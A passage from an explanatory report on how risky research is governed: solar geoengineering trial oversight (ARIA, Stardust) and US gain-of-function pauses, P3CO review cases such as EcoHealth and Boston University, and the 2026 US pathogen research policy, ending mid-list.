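Overruling the committee would at least be embarrassing for ARIA, which undertakes to publish the committee's advice and the chief executive's reply before an experiment begins, and to explain any disagreement. Committee members may also criticise the decision in public. If an experiment is refused, however, ARIA publishes a summary of the advice only when the project ends.

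ARIA pays committee members £575 a day, whatever they recommend. Members include Talati and Jack Stilgoe, who studied SPICE. Piers Forster, the climate scientist who co-chairs the committee, has declared that a contract between Stardust and his research centre at the University of Leeds pays for some of his time. The contract has no non-disclosure agreement, and the centre plans to publish the results whether they are good or bad for the company. The connection is still awkward because the committee is meant to set standards for the whole field.

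#### The Arctic test

By September 2026, only the sea-ice team had carried out an outdoor experiment with ARIA's money, according to ARIA's *Exploring Climate Cooling*. The experiment began in January 2026 on about 0.1 square km of ice in Nunavut, northern Canada, and may expand to between 0.5 and 1 square km if the communities agree.

The committee sent its recommendations on 9 December 2025, and ARIA's chief executive, Ilan Gur, approved the money nine days later. He wrote in ARIA's *Re-thickening Arctic Sea Ice (RASi) outdoor experiment series* (2025) that the communities of Cambridge Bay and Qikiqtarjuaq had given their free, prior and informed consent. He wanted more contact with the national and international Inuit organisations, and told the researchers to explain to residents how to withdraw consent and what would happen if some of them, including Elders, disagreed.

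Gur also asked for an independent check that the project complied with the law and Indigenous rights. If it did not, the programme team was to review the experiments, which is weaker than suspending them. He made this check a condition of an approval he had already given, whereas ARIA's current procedure puts the legal assessment before the committee's review. By early February ARIA described the assessments as final. It has published them along with the committee's advice, Gur's decision, the research licences, a survey of community engagement and the Nunavut Impact Review Board's screening reports.

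That is much more than the public knew about Alameda before the spraying started. But in February 2026 ARIA declined to release its correspondence about outdoor experiments unless the requester narrowed the request, because a search had produced 74,764 results. It had sent the same person 1,020 pages the month before.

#### What comes next

The fog experiment, called BrightSpark, is the most advanced of the experiments planned for Britain. Its researchers have found three possible sites, have begun talking to people nearby, and intend to monitor fog and test equipment at two of the sites this winter. If ARIA approves, they will electrically charge patches of fog about the size of a tennis court in the winter of 2027–28, using roughly as much charge as a person picks up walking across a nylon carpet. The British seawater team will not test outdoors before 2028 and still needs more funding.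 Its first tests would be bursts of spray lasting five to ten minutes.

### Stardust

Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American company founded to profit from stratospheric aerosol injection, has more money than ARIA's programme has allotted to outdoor work, and far more than any other start-up in the field. Talati put its funding at $60 million in December 2025, and the blog post *Geoengineering Startup Stardust Solutions Wants to Use Microscopic Amorphous Silica Particles* (2026) gives a total of $75 million since 2023. The company wants to patent its particles, then sell governments a service that includes making, releasing and monitoring them. It says the particles, which contain silica and calcium carbonate, would be safer than sulphates. SCoPEx also planned to release calcium carbonate.

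It is unclear what Stardust has done outdoors. According to SRM360's *Stardust*, Politico found a 2023 presentation to investors that described undisclosed low-altitude outdoor experiments with "test particles". Stardust told SRM360 that it had only been checking its measuring equipment, using commercial materials such as the white smoke from air shows, and did not consider this a solar geoengineering experiment. SRM360 still lists it as one because the company was testing equipment outdoors to develop the technology. Nobody has published the location, the date or any permission.

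Stardust also reportedly planned to fly modified jets at about 18 km, draw stratospheric air into an onboard chamber and expose the particles to it there, without releasing them from the aircraft. According to later reports, Stardust had no current plans for outdoor tests.

In December 2025 Talati complained that the company had published no peer-reviewed research, had no outside oversight and had not engaged with communities its work might affect. It has since become somewhat more open. In April 2026 it released 14 pages of safety guidelines for solar geoengineering projects (Hiar 2026, *Solar geoengineering startup sets its own rules*), and in May it announced what its particles were made of. But the company wrote the guidelines itself, and no outside body can use them to stop a test, whereas ARIA's chief executive can withhold a grant.

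### Do hidden projects fare better?

Talati argues that publicly visible experiments have met strong opposition and sometimes been cancelled, while similar efforts advance in less visible settings. The best comparison is between Harvard's SCoPEx and a project called SATAN (Stratospheric Aerosol Transport and Nucleation). SATAN's team launched balloons in 2021 and 2022, and one released about 400 g of sulphur dioxide in the stratosphere, according to SRM360. The Harvard team had planned a release of similar size but spent those years under public review and released nothing.

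The first Reef trial also supports Talati's claim. It took place while SCoPEx was under close scrutiny, but hardly anyone noticed, as the title of Legal Planet's *A Solar Geoengineering Milestone Goes Unnoticed* (2020) suggests. In 2022 Chalmin, writing for the campaign site Geoengineering Monitor, listed the details and scale of that year's planned Reef trial as "not available to the public". Stardust's early tests became public only because someone obtained a presentation meant for investors.

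Other cases do not fit this pattern. The Alameda organisers kept quiet and were stopped within weeks of starting. Make Sunsets advertised its launches because it had credits to sell, and it carried on through two years of publicity. *Little fluffy clouds may help save Australia's Great Barrier Reef* (Reuters, in Lincoln Daily News, 2021) covered the Reef researchers' second trial, and their work continued. The Arctic team had more public review than any of these projects and still went ahead. Nobody can say what share of secret trials go ahead, because neither a quietly abandoned trial nor a successful one would leave a trace.

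What researchers call their work seems to matter at least as much as whether people can see it. Of the six activities on SRM360's list that were not cancelled, three were not presented as solar geoengineering by their teams. The Reef team calls its work local adaptation. CLOUDLAB, which has seeded clouds in the Alps since 2021, is presented as cloud research, as E-PEACE was. Opponents of solar geoengineering had less reason to object, and in Australia the people nearest the trials also stood to gain if the method saved the coral.

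Whether anyone can block a release also matters. SPICE needed its funder to release the money, SCoPEx needed a launch company, and the Alameda team needed the city's consent, but Make Sunsets needed none of these. On the Reef, a park authority could have refused, but it was responsible for protecting the coral that the researchers were trying to save.

The Arctic experiment is the strongest evidence that an openly labelled and reviewed project can go ahead, though it put water on ice and released no particles into the air. BrightSpark will be a closer test of Talati's claim because its researchers plan to alter fog in the British countryside and have told nearby residents more than a year in advance.

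## How was gain-of-function research first paused, and what ended the pauses?

Twice, whole classes of pathogen experiments stopped at once, whereas funders, city councils and launch companies stopped solar geoengineering trials one at a time. Influenza researchers suspended some of their own work in January 2012, and the US government withheld funding from a wider range of studies in October 2014. Both became known as pauses, but the second was a moratorium because it was to last until the government adopted a new policy.

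### Two studies of bird flu

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had made an H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers often use ferrets as stand-ins for people because their airways are similar to ours. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, of the universities of Wisconsin and Tokyo, had separately obtained a similar result. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had paid for both studies.

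People had nearly always caught H5N1 from birds, and before these studies nobody knew whether the virus could adapt to spread between mammals. The studies showed that it could after relatively few genetic changes, but they didn't show how likely those changes were to occur in nature.

This was a useful warning for health agencies, but the altered viruses might escape, and the papers might help a terrorist or hostile government make them. The way Fouchier announced the result added to the alarm. He told the conference that someone had convinced him to do something "really, really stupid", according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015).

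Nobody accused Fouchier of breaking a rule. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch political scientist interviewed in that article, points out that Fouchier had even sat on the advisory board for the Dutch code of conduct on biosecurity. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) explains that the United States had no general policy on research that could create pandemic pathogens. Officials took notice only after both teams had finished their experiments, and the immediate question was whether to publish the results.

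### Whether to publish

Fouchier had sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. The US government asked for advice from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts on legitimate research that others could misuse. The board could only advise and had no power over the journals.

In December 2011 the NSABB unanimously advised the journals to print the main conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work, and the journals held the papers back. The board's members called the recommendation unprecedented for the life sciences. They compared the moment to 1975, when biologists met at Asilomar in California to agree on safety rules for genetic engineering after suspending some of their own experiments. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1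 Avian Influenza* (2013) includes their explanation among its official statements.

The plan needed a secure way to send the missing details to scientists and health officials who had a good reason to see them. In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) brought together 22 people, including the researchers, who concluded that nobody could set up such a system quickly. They also thought leaving out the details would achieve little, because the techniques were familiar and a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing. They preferred full publication after a public explanation of the research and a safety review.

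The NSABB met again in March and changed its mind. Both teams had revised their papers by then, and MDedge reported that Fouchier had said his virus spread less easily and was less deadly than early press reports suggested. According to the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), most members now thought that the papers would not help anyone cause harm in the near term, and that knowing the mutations might help health agencies spot dangerous strains. They also feared that withholding the information would damage cooperation with countries where the virus was circulating.

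The board voted unanimously for Kawaoka's paper but only 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's virus looked as dangerous as the strain he had started from, and that his paper could be misused soon. They also doubted that surveillance was good enough to use the information. Outsiders cannot easily judge who was right, because the board also considered unpublished data and a classified briefing. Kawaoka's paper appeared in May 2012 and Fouchier's in June.

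### The voluntary pause

On 20 January 2012, while the papers were on hold, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause in some of their research. They would not try to make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals, or experiment with strains that already spread between ferrets. The NSABB's chair, Paul Keim, had promoted the idea along with Fouchier and Kawaoka, according to CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*. NIH and other US agencies said they would observe the pause too.

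The announcement set a 60-day pause but no real condition for restarting. The researchers said only that they wanted time to find "the best solutions" to the problems their work had raised. A month later, participants at the WHO meeting advised them to continue the pause until the relevant authorities had settled the safety and security requirements for such work. That had not happened when the 60 days ended, so the researchers extended the pause.

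The researchers declared the pause over in January 2013. Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues wrote in *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu* that its aims had "been met in some countries and are close to being met in others". So the condition for ending the pause was only partly met, and the researchers who judged it wanted to return to work. The United States was still finishing its rules. NIH had discussed a draft with flu researchers in December, but its parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), did not issue the final version until 21 February.

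Those rules required a review above NIH before the agency could fund a project likely to make H5N1 spread through the air between mammals. A refusal at that level was binding. Among other conditions, the virus had to be one that could evolve naturally, and there had to be no safer way to answer the same question. Epstein considers the first condition the most important, because if a virus could not evolve naturally, the laboratory would be the only likely source of an outbreak. In August 2013 HHS extended the rules to H7N9, another bird flu, which had begun killing people in China.

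### The Dutch export licence

The Dutch government had its own dispute with Fouchier. Many officials wanted to stop his paper but had no law designed for doing so. They saw an export licence as the only tool they had, according to *Gain-of-Function Debate* (van der Bruggen, 2015). European Union rules restrict exports of technology with both civil and military uses, and their list includes highly pathogenic H5 flu viruses. Dutch officials decided that sending the manuscript to an American journal was an export and so required a licence. *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations* (Enemark, 2017) describes this as the first time a European government had required an export licence for a scientific manuscript.

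Fouchier at first planned to publish without an export licence, although he risked up to six years in prison and a $102,000 fine (CIDRAP, *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*). He then applied under protest, and the government granted the licence on 27 April 2012.

Erasmus sued anyway. The export rules exempt basic scientific research and information already in the public domain, and Fouchier argued that both exemptions covered his work. In September 2013 a court in Haarlem disagreed, holding that making H5N1 airborne was "a practical goal" and that scientists could not decide for themselves whether their work was basic research. Fouchier replied that by that reasoning, hundreds of papers a year across the European Union would need permits (CIDRAP, *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*, 2013).

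In the summer of 2015, an appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling without deciding whether a government could lawfully demand a licence for a paper like Fouchier's. The judges said Erasmus had nothing to sue about because it had received its licence. Van der Bruggen thought that to settle the question, someone would have to go to court before applying for a licence or after being refused one. Meanwhile, the government continued to tell parliament that the export-control law applied to publishing such results, as an answer in the official gazette, Officiële Bekendmakingen, shows.

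An export licence was a poor tool for this problem. Enemark points out that the government could only forbid publication or allow it in full. He proposes a licence for sharing results with selected recipients, but that would need the kind of secure system that the WHO group had found impractical at short notice. A licence for the paper also came too late to affect the experiment. The Dutch academy of sciences recommended a permanent board that researchers could consult from the funding stage on, but the government rejected the idea in October 2014, saying that its own offices had enough expertise. Van der Bruggen, who had worked for the academy, objected that those offices were not independent.

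### The US funding pause

Laboratory accidents revived the argument in 2014. Staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have been exposed to live anthrax that should have been inactivated, and the agency sent a deadly flu virus to a laboratory that had asked for a mild one. NIH found forgotten vials of smallpox. None of these accidents involved an enhanced pathogen, but they happened at government institutions that should have had some of the country's best safety procedures.

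Scientists split into two groups. The Cambridge Working Group wanted to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until someone had objectively measured the risks and benefits and compared the work with safer methods. Scientists for Science, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that researchers could do the work safely and that its benefits were hard to assess because results were often unexpected.

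On 17 October 2014 the White House announced the funding pause. It applied to influenza and to the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, two severe respiratory diseases. Agencies could not release new money for work "reasonably anticipated" to make these viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. An agency head could make an exception if the research was urgently necessary for public health or national security. The U.S. Government (2014) promised to end the pause once it adopted a new policy, and expected to do so in less than a year.

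The government had less control over work it had already funded. It stopped projects under contract but could only ask researchers with existing grants to pause voluntarily, according to answers the U.S. Government (2014) published in November. It asked the same of researchers funded by other sources. NIH sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects that might be affected. Its director, Francis Collins, later said 21 projects had been paused.

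### A mouse is a mammal

Virologists soon complained that the definition was too broad. Ralph Baric was trying to alter the MERS virus to make mice ill, because researchers needed sick mice to test vaccines and drugs. He was not trying to change how the virus spread. He told NPR that the change would probably make the virus more dangerous to mice. His work had to stop because the pause covered experiments that could make the virus more harmful to any mammal.

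At an NSABB meeting five days after the announcement, other MERS researchers said it was a bad time to halt such work because new cases were still appearing. Stacey Schultz-Cherry, a flu researcher, said her stop-work order even covered projects that tracked circulating flu viruses. KBIA (2014) carried NPR's account of the meeting.

NIH dealt with the surveillance problem fairly quickly. In November 2014, an official told the NSABB that the agency had never meant to stop surveillance or the routine study of natural viruses, and had written to the affected researchers to say so. The board still voted 20 to 1 for a statement of concern that asked for a clearer scope and faster exceptions, according to its *Meeting Minutes* (2014). KPBS (2014) reported that by 18 December some MERS researchers had permission to resume their mouse experiments.

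Meanwhile, other agencies decided they had nothing to pause. An internal CDC board cleared the agency's projects on vaccines and drug resistance. The Department of Agriculture said its bird flu work was in poultry, so it did not usually involve mammals. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist and leading critic of gain-of-function research, questioned the CDC's conclusion and suggested supporters were overstating the research's value. Mark Denison, a coronavirus researcher, answered that there was still no animal model for MERS.

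Denison's example supports Baric's experiments better than Fouchier's. The mouse work would help test treatments for a disease that was already killing people, whereas Lipsitch worried mainly about viruses that might start a new pandemic. He argued that accidents usually came from human mistakes, which better buildings could not prevent, and that work on enhanced viruses had done "almost nothing to improve our preparedness for pandemic". The virologists had good reason to complain about the definition, but that complaint did not address Lipsitch's objection to the most dangerous experiments.

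NIH eventually exempted 10 of the 21 affected projects, which resumed while the pause was still in force. Five concerned flu and five MERS, according to the *New York Times* report *A Federal Ban on Making Lethal Viruses Is Lifted*.

### Three years instead of one

The government had allowed six months for expert advice and three months to write the policy, but the advice alone took 19 months. The NSABB first had to advise on how to assess the risks and benefits. A contractor, Gryphon Scientific, then carried out the study and delivered it in April 2016. NIH also commissioned an ethical analysis, *Gain-of-Function Research*, and the National Academies held two public symposia. The two camps still disagreed after seeing the contractor's risk calculations.

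In May 2016 the NSABB recommended reviewing individual projects rather than allowing or forbidding the whole field. It also dropped the list of named viruses. Extra review would apply if researchers could reasonably expect to produce a pathogen likely both to spread uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death. A virus adapted to sicken mice would probably fall outside that definition. Projects that met the definition would have to satisfy eight principles. The board kept the earlier requirements about natural evolution and safer methods, and added that the potential benefits had to justify the risks and the research had to be ethically justifiable.

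The board expected surveillance and vaccine production to be exempt from the extra review in most cases, but not if they would create a pathogen with both dangerous properties. In January 2017, the White House issued guidance that largely followed the board's advice but exempted surveillance and vaccine work altogether. Epstein, who attended NSABB meetings for the Department of Homeland Security, says the full exemption contradicted the board's explicit advice.

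Under the guidance, each department had to write its own review procedure before it could end the pause. HHS issued one on 19 December 2017, and NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* followed the same day. No other department wrote one, so the pause formally remained in force for the rest of the government.

The government therefore met its condition for HHS, more than two years late. This condition was easier to verify than the one for the voluntary pause, because anyone could see whether a policy existed, but it did not require anyone to show that the experiments were worth their risks. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, called the new standard "insufficient to protect the public" because benefits did not explicitly have to outweigh risks. Lipsitch considered the formal review a small step forward but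 thought a proper review should refuse such experiments, and he also wanted restrictions on privately funded work. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* quoted both scientists.

Collins told reporters that the new policy was not a particularly significant change, since NIH had already been approving some of the work case by case. He called the 11 projects that never received an exemption "probably obsolete", according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*. But Fouchier hoped to resubmit his proposals on H5 and H7 bird flu, which NIH had approved before the pause and then put on hold.

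## What did case-by-case review of pathogen research catch and miss?

In December 2017, the Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO) framework replaced the US pause on funding a whole class of experiments with reviews of individual proposals. By July 2025, the reviewers had seen only four proposals, and each had been changed or gone unfunded. Three other cases caused public disputes but never reached the reviewers.

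### How the review worked

After an ordinary scientific review, the agency that wanted to fund the research had to decide whether the work was "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use" an enhanced pathogen with pandemic potential. If so, the agency sent the proposal to a committee run by its parent department, HHS. The committee could review only proposals that the agency referred.

HHS's *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017) used the NSABB's two tests. A pathogen counted as a potential pandemic pathogen only if it was likely both to spread uncontrollably among people and to be highly virulent. The framework excluded surveillance work, vaccine work and viruses found in nature, however dangerous those viruses were.

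The committee judged each proposal by eight criteria and was supposed to recommend against funding it if it failed any of them. The pathogen had to be a credible source of a future pandemic, independent experts had to have found the science sound, and the laboratory had to show that it could work safely and respond to accidents. The proposal also had to meet the NSABB's conditions on benefits, safer methods and ethics. The other criteria covered responsible publication and continued supervision.

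HHS listed the kinds of expertise the committee needed, such as biosafety, law, ethics and public health, but did not publish its members' names or qualifications. Officials said staff had received threats over their supposed involvement in gain-of-function research. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, acknowledged the threats in *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), but thought HHS could at least describe the members' expertise. Without that information, GAO could not tell whether the committee was competent.

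The committee could only advise the funding agency, which made the final decision and reported it to HHS and the White House science office. Under the earlier bird flu rules, which P3CO replaced, a refusal by officials above NIH had been binding. HHS officials told GAO that when the policy was drafted, the National Security Council had insisted on leaving the final decision to the funder, on the grounds that only the funder had authority to award money and attach conditions.

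### Four proposals in seven years

All four proposals came through the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH most involved in this research. Two were bird flu projects that had passed scientific review in 2013 and then lost their funding for gain-of-function work in the 2014 pause. NIAID referred them to the committee in 2018. According to HHS, the committee found no safer way to answer the same questions and approved both projects with changes to increase the benefits and reduce the risks. NIAID released the money in 2019. GAO found that NIAID had adopted the committee's conditions for both awards, including extra reporting.

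In 2019 NIAID referred a proposal for a group of influenza research centres to the review committee. Only part of the proposal involved enhanced pathogens. That part never received funding, but HHS and GAO disagree about why. HHS now says the committee found it unacceptable as proposed. GAO reported in 2023 that the committee would have accepted the proposal with more precautions, and that NIH funded it only after the researchers switched to other methods, which would mean NIH was more cautious than the committee.

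The last proposal, referred in 2024, consisted mainly of work on enhanced pathogens. The committee found that work unacceptable, and NIAID funded none of the project.

HHS published a description of a reviewed project only after an agency had decided to fund it, which was too late for outsiders to object to the award. HHS has not published the contents of the 2024 proposal because nobody funded it, so outsiders cannot judge whether the committee was right to reject it.

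It is hard to say whether four proposals is too few, because work on enhanced pathogens may be rare. *High Risk Research* (GAO, 2026) reports that NIH supported 200 to 300 projects a year involving the pathogens and toxins covered by a separate policy on research that others could misuse. That figure is not a count of missed referrals, because it includes work on toxins, which cannot spread from person to person.

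Researchers may also have changed their plans to avoid the committee. When NIAID's internal screeners decided a proposal needed departmental review, they let the researchers choose whether to go through the review, modify or remove the work in question, or submit a new proposal. A researcher who removed the risky part would not appear in the committee's record, even though the prospect of review had changed the experiment.

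More worryingly, NIAID may have kept back proposals it should have referred for outside review. Its own staff and leaders made up the screening committee, so the institute that wanted to fund a project also decided whether anyone else would examine it. NIAID told staff to "err on the side of inclusion", but outsiders could not check whether they did.

### The EcoHealth Alliance grant

In 2014 NIH awarded a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, to study the risk of bat coronaviruses infecting people. EcoHealth passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. The later dispute over the origin of COVID-19 made the grant a political issue and made Congress much more interested in how NIH supervised such research.

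NIAID twice decided the experiments did not fall under the special rules. In 2016 its staff read a progress report and asked EcoHealth whether the funding pause applied. EcoHealth replied that the work was highly unlikely to produce anything capable of causing disease, and NIAID let it continue. In 2018 NIAID examined the grant again under P3CO and did not refer it for further review. Officials later told GAO that these bat viruses did not count as potential pandemic pathogens because nobody had shown the viruses could infect people. They also said they had not expected the experiments to make the viruses more dangerous to humans. The Congressional Research Service notes that critics thought both the pause and P3CO should have covered the work.

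NIAID allowed for the possibility that it was wrong. In July 2016 it told EcoHealth to stop the experiments and report immediately if an altered virus grew more than a set amount. The 2018 grant terms repeated the duty to report, with the limit at ten times the growth of the natural strain, and added that HHS might then have to review the research. But this safeguard depended on EcoHealth reporting the result and NIH noticing if it didn't.

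EcoHealth's progress report for the year ending in May 2019 was due in September 2019. NIH staff should have followed up within 30 days of the deadline, but *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor Awards and Subawards* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2023) found no evidence that they had contacted EcoHealth about it before July 2021. NIH asked for the report that month and received it on 3 August. The audit calls this failure particularly concerning because NIH had already raised questions about the research.

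When NIH finally read the report, it concluded that a virus in one of the Wuhan experiments had exceeded the growth limit. EcoHealth disagreed and said it had already described the experiment in the previous year's report. The inspector general did not judge the science, and could not have settled the matter from the paperwork because even NIH could not tell whether the two reports described the same experiment. The audit found that an annual report was not "immediate" notification, but also that NIH had never clearly explained how or how quickly EcoHealth should notify it.

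NIH also handled the end of the grant badly. In April 2020 it terminated the grant "for convenience", which was not a valid reason under federal rules, and did not tell EcoHealth how to appeal. It reinstated the grant in July and suspended it the same day. Meanwhile, NIAID staff had noticed a possible reference to enhanced pathogens in a new EcoHealth application. After a week of questions, they decided that the application did not need review, without even sending it to NIAID's own screening committee. They again relied on a condition that EcoHealth stop work and report certain results.

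The inspector general recommended that NIH check whether NIAID staff were really erring on the side of inclusion. In May 2024 HHS suspended EcoHealth from federal funding and proposed to debar it. The chairman of the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic announced this at a hearing.

### The Boston University study

In October 2022, researchers at Boston University posted a study of why the omicron variant of COVID-19 was relatively mild. They had combined parts of omicron and the original strain to make a hybrid virus, which killed 80% of infected mice. None of the mice infected with omicron died, according to Gillum and Vogel (2022) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. But the original strain had killed all the mice in earlier research, as Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in the *New York Times*. The framework did not specify whether to compare the hybrid's lethality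 with that of omicron or the original strain.

NIAID had not known about the hybrid virus. Emily Erbelding, a NIAID official, said the agency would have wanted to discuss the plans in advance and could have sent them to the HHS committee, according to Live Science's *Lab-made COVID-19 hybrid sparks controversy*. The university replied that it did not have to tell NIH because it had paid for the experiments itself. Its biosafety committee and the Boston Public Health Commission had approved the experiments.

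The researchers had nevertheless credited five NIH grants in their paper. The university's research head told NIH that three of the credits were mistakes, because those grants had supported tools and materials the team later used, but not this study (Waters, 2022). The other two had paid for shared equipment. By this account, NIH money had helped make the experiment possible without bringing it under P3CO.

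Syra Madad, a member of the NSABB, thought the experiment met the criteria for review. Jesse Bloom, a virologist, did not consider it particularly risky, because the virus circulating among people had already evolved far beyond the strains in the hybrid. Both could be right, since the committee might well have reviewed the study and approved it.

Other researchers had done similar work without a public rebuke. Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration had published a study using comparable hybrids the month before. The agency said P3CO did not apply because they were trying to understand the virus, not make it more potent. That is a poor reason, because the framework's test was what researchers could reasonably anticipate, whatever their intentions. NIH had also reviewed proposals from a team in Texas to alter coronaviruses in a similar way, but did not send the proposals to the committee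 and would not say why.

### The mpox proposal

In 2022 Bernard Moss, a scientist at NIAID, told *Science* that he intended to put genes from a more lethal strain of the mpox virus into a less deadly one. Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked whether anyone had reviewed the plan under P3CO. Health officials and Moss insisted that the experiment had never taken place and was purely hypothetical.

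NIAID's biosafety committee had approved the mpox experiment in June 2015, according to the Washington Examiner's *House Republicans accuse HHS of lying about lethal mpox project*. HHS eventually admitted this, Axios (2024) reported. The House Republicans' staff report accused officials of deliberate deception. The approval does not show that anyone carried out the experiment, and the staff said only that they needed more evidence to be confident that it had not happened, according to The Hill's *House GOP says health officials misled investigation of mpox research*. In July 2024 the House committee's leaders demanded more documents and threatened a subpoena.

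NIAID had not referred the mpox plan to HHS by September 2022, and the three proposals then on the HHS committee's record all concerned influenza. P3CO did not exist in 2015, and the pause in force that year covered only influenza, SARS and MERS. Even under P3CO, the plan would probably have escaped review because mpox did not count as a potential pandemic pathogen. Yet the Republican report estimated that the experiment could have produced a virus that killed 10% to 15% of the people it infected.

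Another weakness in NIH's checks on its own laboratories was that, until September 2022, NIH policy did not require the internal body that reviews its scientists' work to look for enhanced pathogens.

### Calls for wider review

In 2023, GAO mainly criticized HHS for never having defined "reasonably anticipated". One expert told GAO that some people might read the phrase as "more likely than not" and others as "certain". HHS and CDC officials agreed that more clarity would help. NIH officials thought the rule was clear enough, although NIAID had written its own guidance on how to apply it.

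GAO also wanted HHS to explain how the committee applied its criteria. HHS worried about exposing researchers' intellectual property, and NIH wanted reviewers to be able to speak freely. These concerns justify withholding parts of a proposal, but not keeping the general method secret. According to GAO, HHS neither accepted nor rejected the two recommendations and had not carried out either by December 2025.

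The NSABB wanted to change the definition. In its preliminary findings, the board warned that a pathogen could threaten public health or national security by spreading very widely even if it was not "highly virulent", as COVID-19 had just shown (NSABB, 2022). It proposed considering transmissibility and virulence together and ending the exemption for surveillance and vaccine work. The board endorsed its final recommendations with minor changes on 27 January 2023, as CIDRAP reported, and NIH sent them to the health secretary that March.

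Some scientists feared that wider review would slow public health work. Robert Garry, a virologist at Tulane University, wanted clear instructions on the paperwork so that researchers could get on with responding to outbreaks. Delays could hold up work like the Texas experiments, in which researchers used altered viruses to study how well vaccines protected against omicron without waiting months for samples from patients.

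CDC had already faced this problem with the Federal Select Agent Program, which requires laboratories to register before handling listed pathogens, whoever funds the work. If CDC had listed the COVID-19 virus, laboratories would have had to report every sample that contained it, and only registered laboratories with vetted staff could have used it to develop treatments. The law limited emergency exemptions to 60 days. CDC instead listed certain hybrids of the SARS and COVID-19 viruses in November 2021, after an institution voluntarily told it about planned research. Boston University's hybrid combined two COVID-19 strains, so it was not on the list.

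That is a strong argument against putting a common virus on the select agent list during a pandemic, but a weaker one against sending a few more unusual experiments to a committee that received no proposals between 2019 and 2024. Ending the exemption for surveillance and vaccines could still have caused real delays unless HHS found a way to clear routine work quickly.

A broader definition might have covered the mpox plan, but it would not by itself have caught the Boston study, because the university had paid for the experiments and NIAID did not know about them. Karmella Haynes, an NSABB member, favoured a policy that applied regardless of funding, but said it was beyond the board's remit to work out how to enforce it. Richard Ebright, the Rutgers biologist who had criticised P3CO from the start, told Zimmer and Mueller that no recommendation would "add up to anything" unless the government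 gave it the force of law.

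## What does the 2026 US policy on pathogen research forbid, and who decides?

In May 2024 the White House adopted some of the changes that P3CO's critics had asked for. Its new policy had one category for dual-use research, meaning legitimate work whose results someone could use to make a weapon, and another for work on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. Researchers and their institutions would screen proposals first, then send the riskiest to federal reviewers. *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (Science, 2024) reported that more studies would need special review than before, though the rules were narrower than an earlier proposal. Britschgi (2025) points out in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* that funding agencies such as NIH would still have decided which experiments needed the tougher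 review, which was also a weakness of P3CO.

The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the U.S. Government's *Implementation Guidance for the United States Government Policy for Oversight* (2024). On 5 May, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) 120 days to revise or replace the policy. Britschgi writes that the administration had already suspended it in January. Two months after the order, the Congressional Research Service (2025) still found it unclear whether the older rules applied in the meantime.

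### The suspensions of 2025

The order directed agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" at least until the new policy was ready. Agencies could make exceptions but had to report them to OSTP, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. The order also ended funding for such work in "countries of concern" such as China.

NIH stopped considering new grants for this research two days later. In June it announced it would terminate projects run by foreign organisations in countries of concern or countries with inadequate oversight, and suspend all the others. It also told grant holders to review their own work, according to the notice quoted by the University of Maine.

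In July NIH suspended 40 projects, and even people who wanted tighter controls criticised its choices. Britschgi reports that many of the projects concerned bacteria or fungi that posed little risk to the public, and almost none concerned viruses. About half were on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and can be treated, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute. NIH also stopped some antibody studies that had no direct connection with a pathogen. Britschgi cites a Daily Caller reporter who said that Ralph Baric's MERS work, which the 2014 pause had interrupted, was not on the list.

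Rutgers biologist Richard Ebright accused the NIH staff responsible for virology of failing to report their projects. He counted dozens of studies of SARS, MERS and bird flu viruses that he thought met the definition. His explanation is possible, but the list shows only which projects NIH stopped, not why it didn't stop others. NIH had also asked researchers to identify work that would then lose its funding, which was likely to produce uneven results even if nobody at NIH resisted the order.

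OSTP missed its deadline of 2 September 2025. Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers geneticist who had advised NIH on the drafts until it let him go in August, saw no practical reason for the delay. He said the internal arguments were about how much the public would see, and whether officials could bypass the process on national security grounds. OSTP approved the policy on 20 July 2026 and the government released it on 28 July, almost eleven months late.

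### What counts as dangerous

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) forbids federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research at home or abroad. A project has to meet two conditions to count as dangerous. First, it must aim at, achieve or carry "a substantial risk" of at least one of seven outcomes:

- making a biological agent more harmful
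- disrupting a useful immune response to the agent, or making a vaccine work less well against it
- making the agent resistant to useful medical or agricultural treatments, or harder to detect
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing which species or tissues it can infect
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
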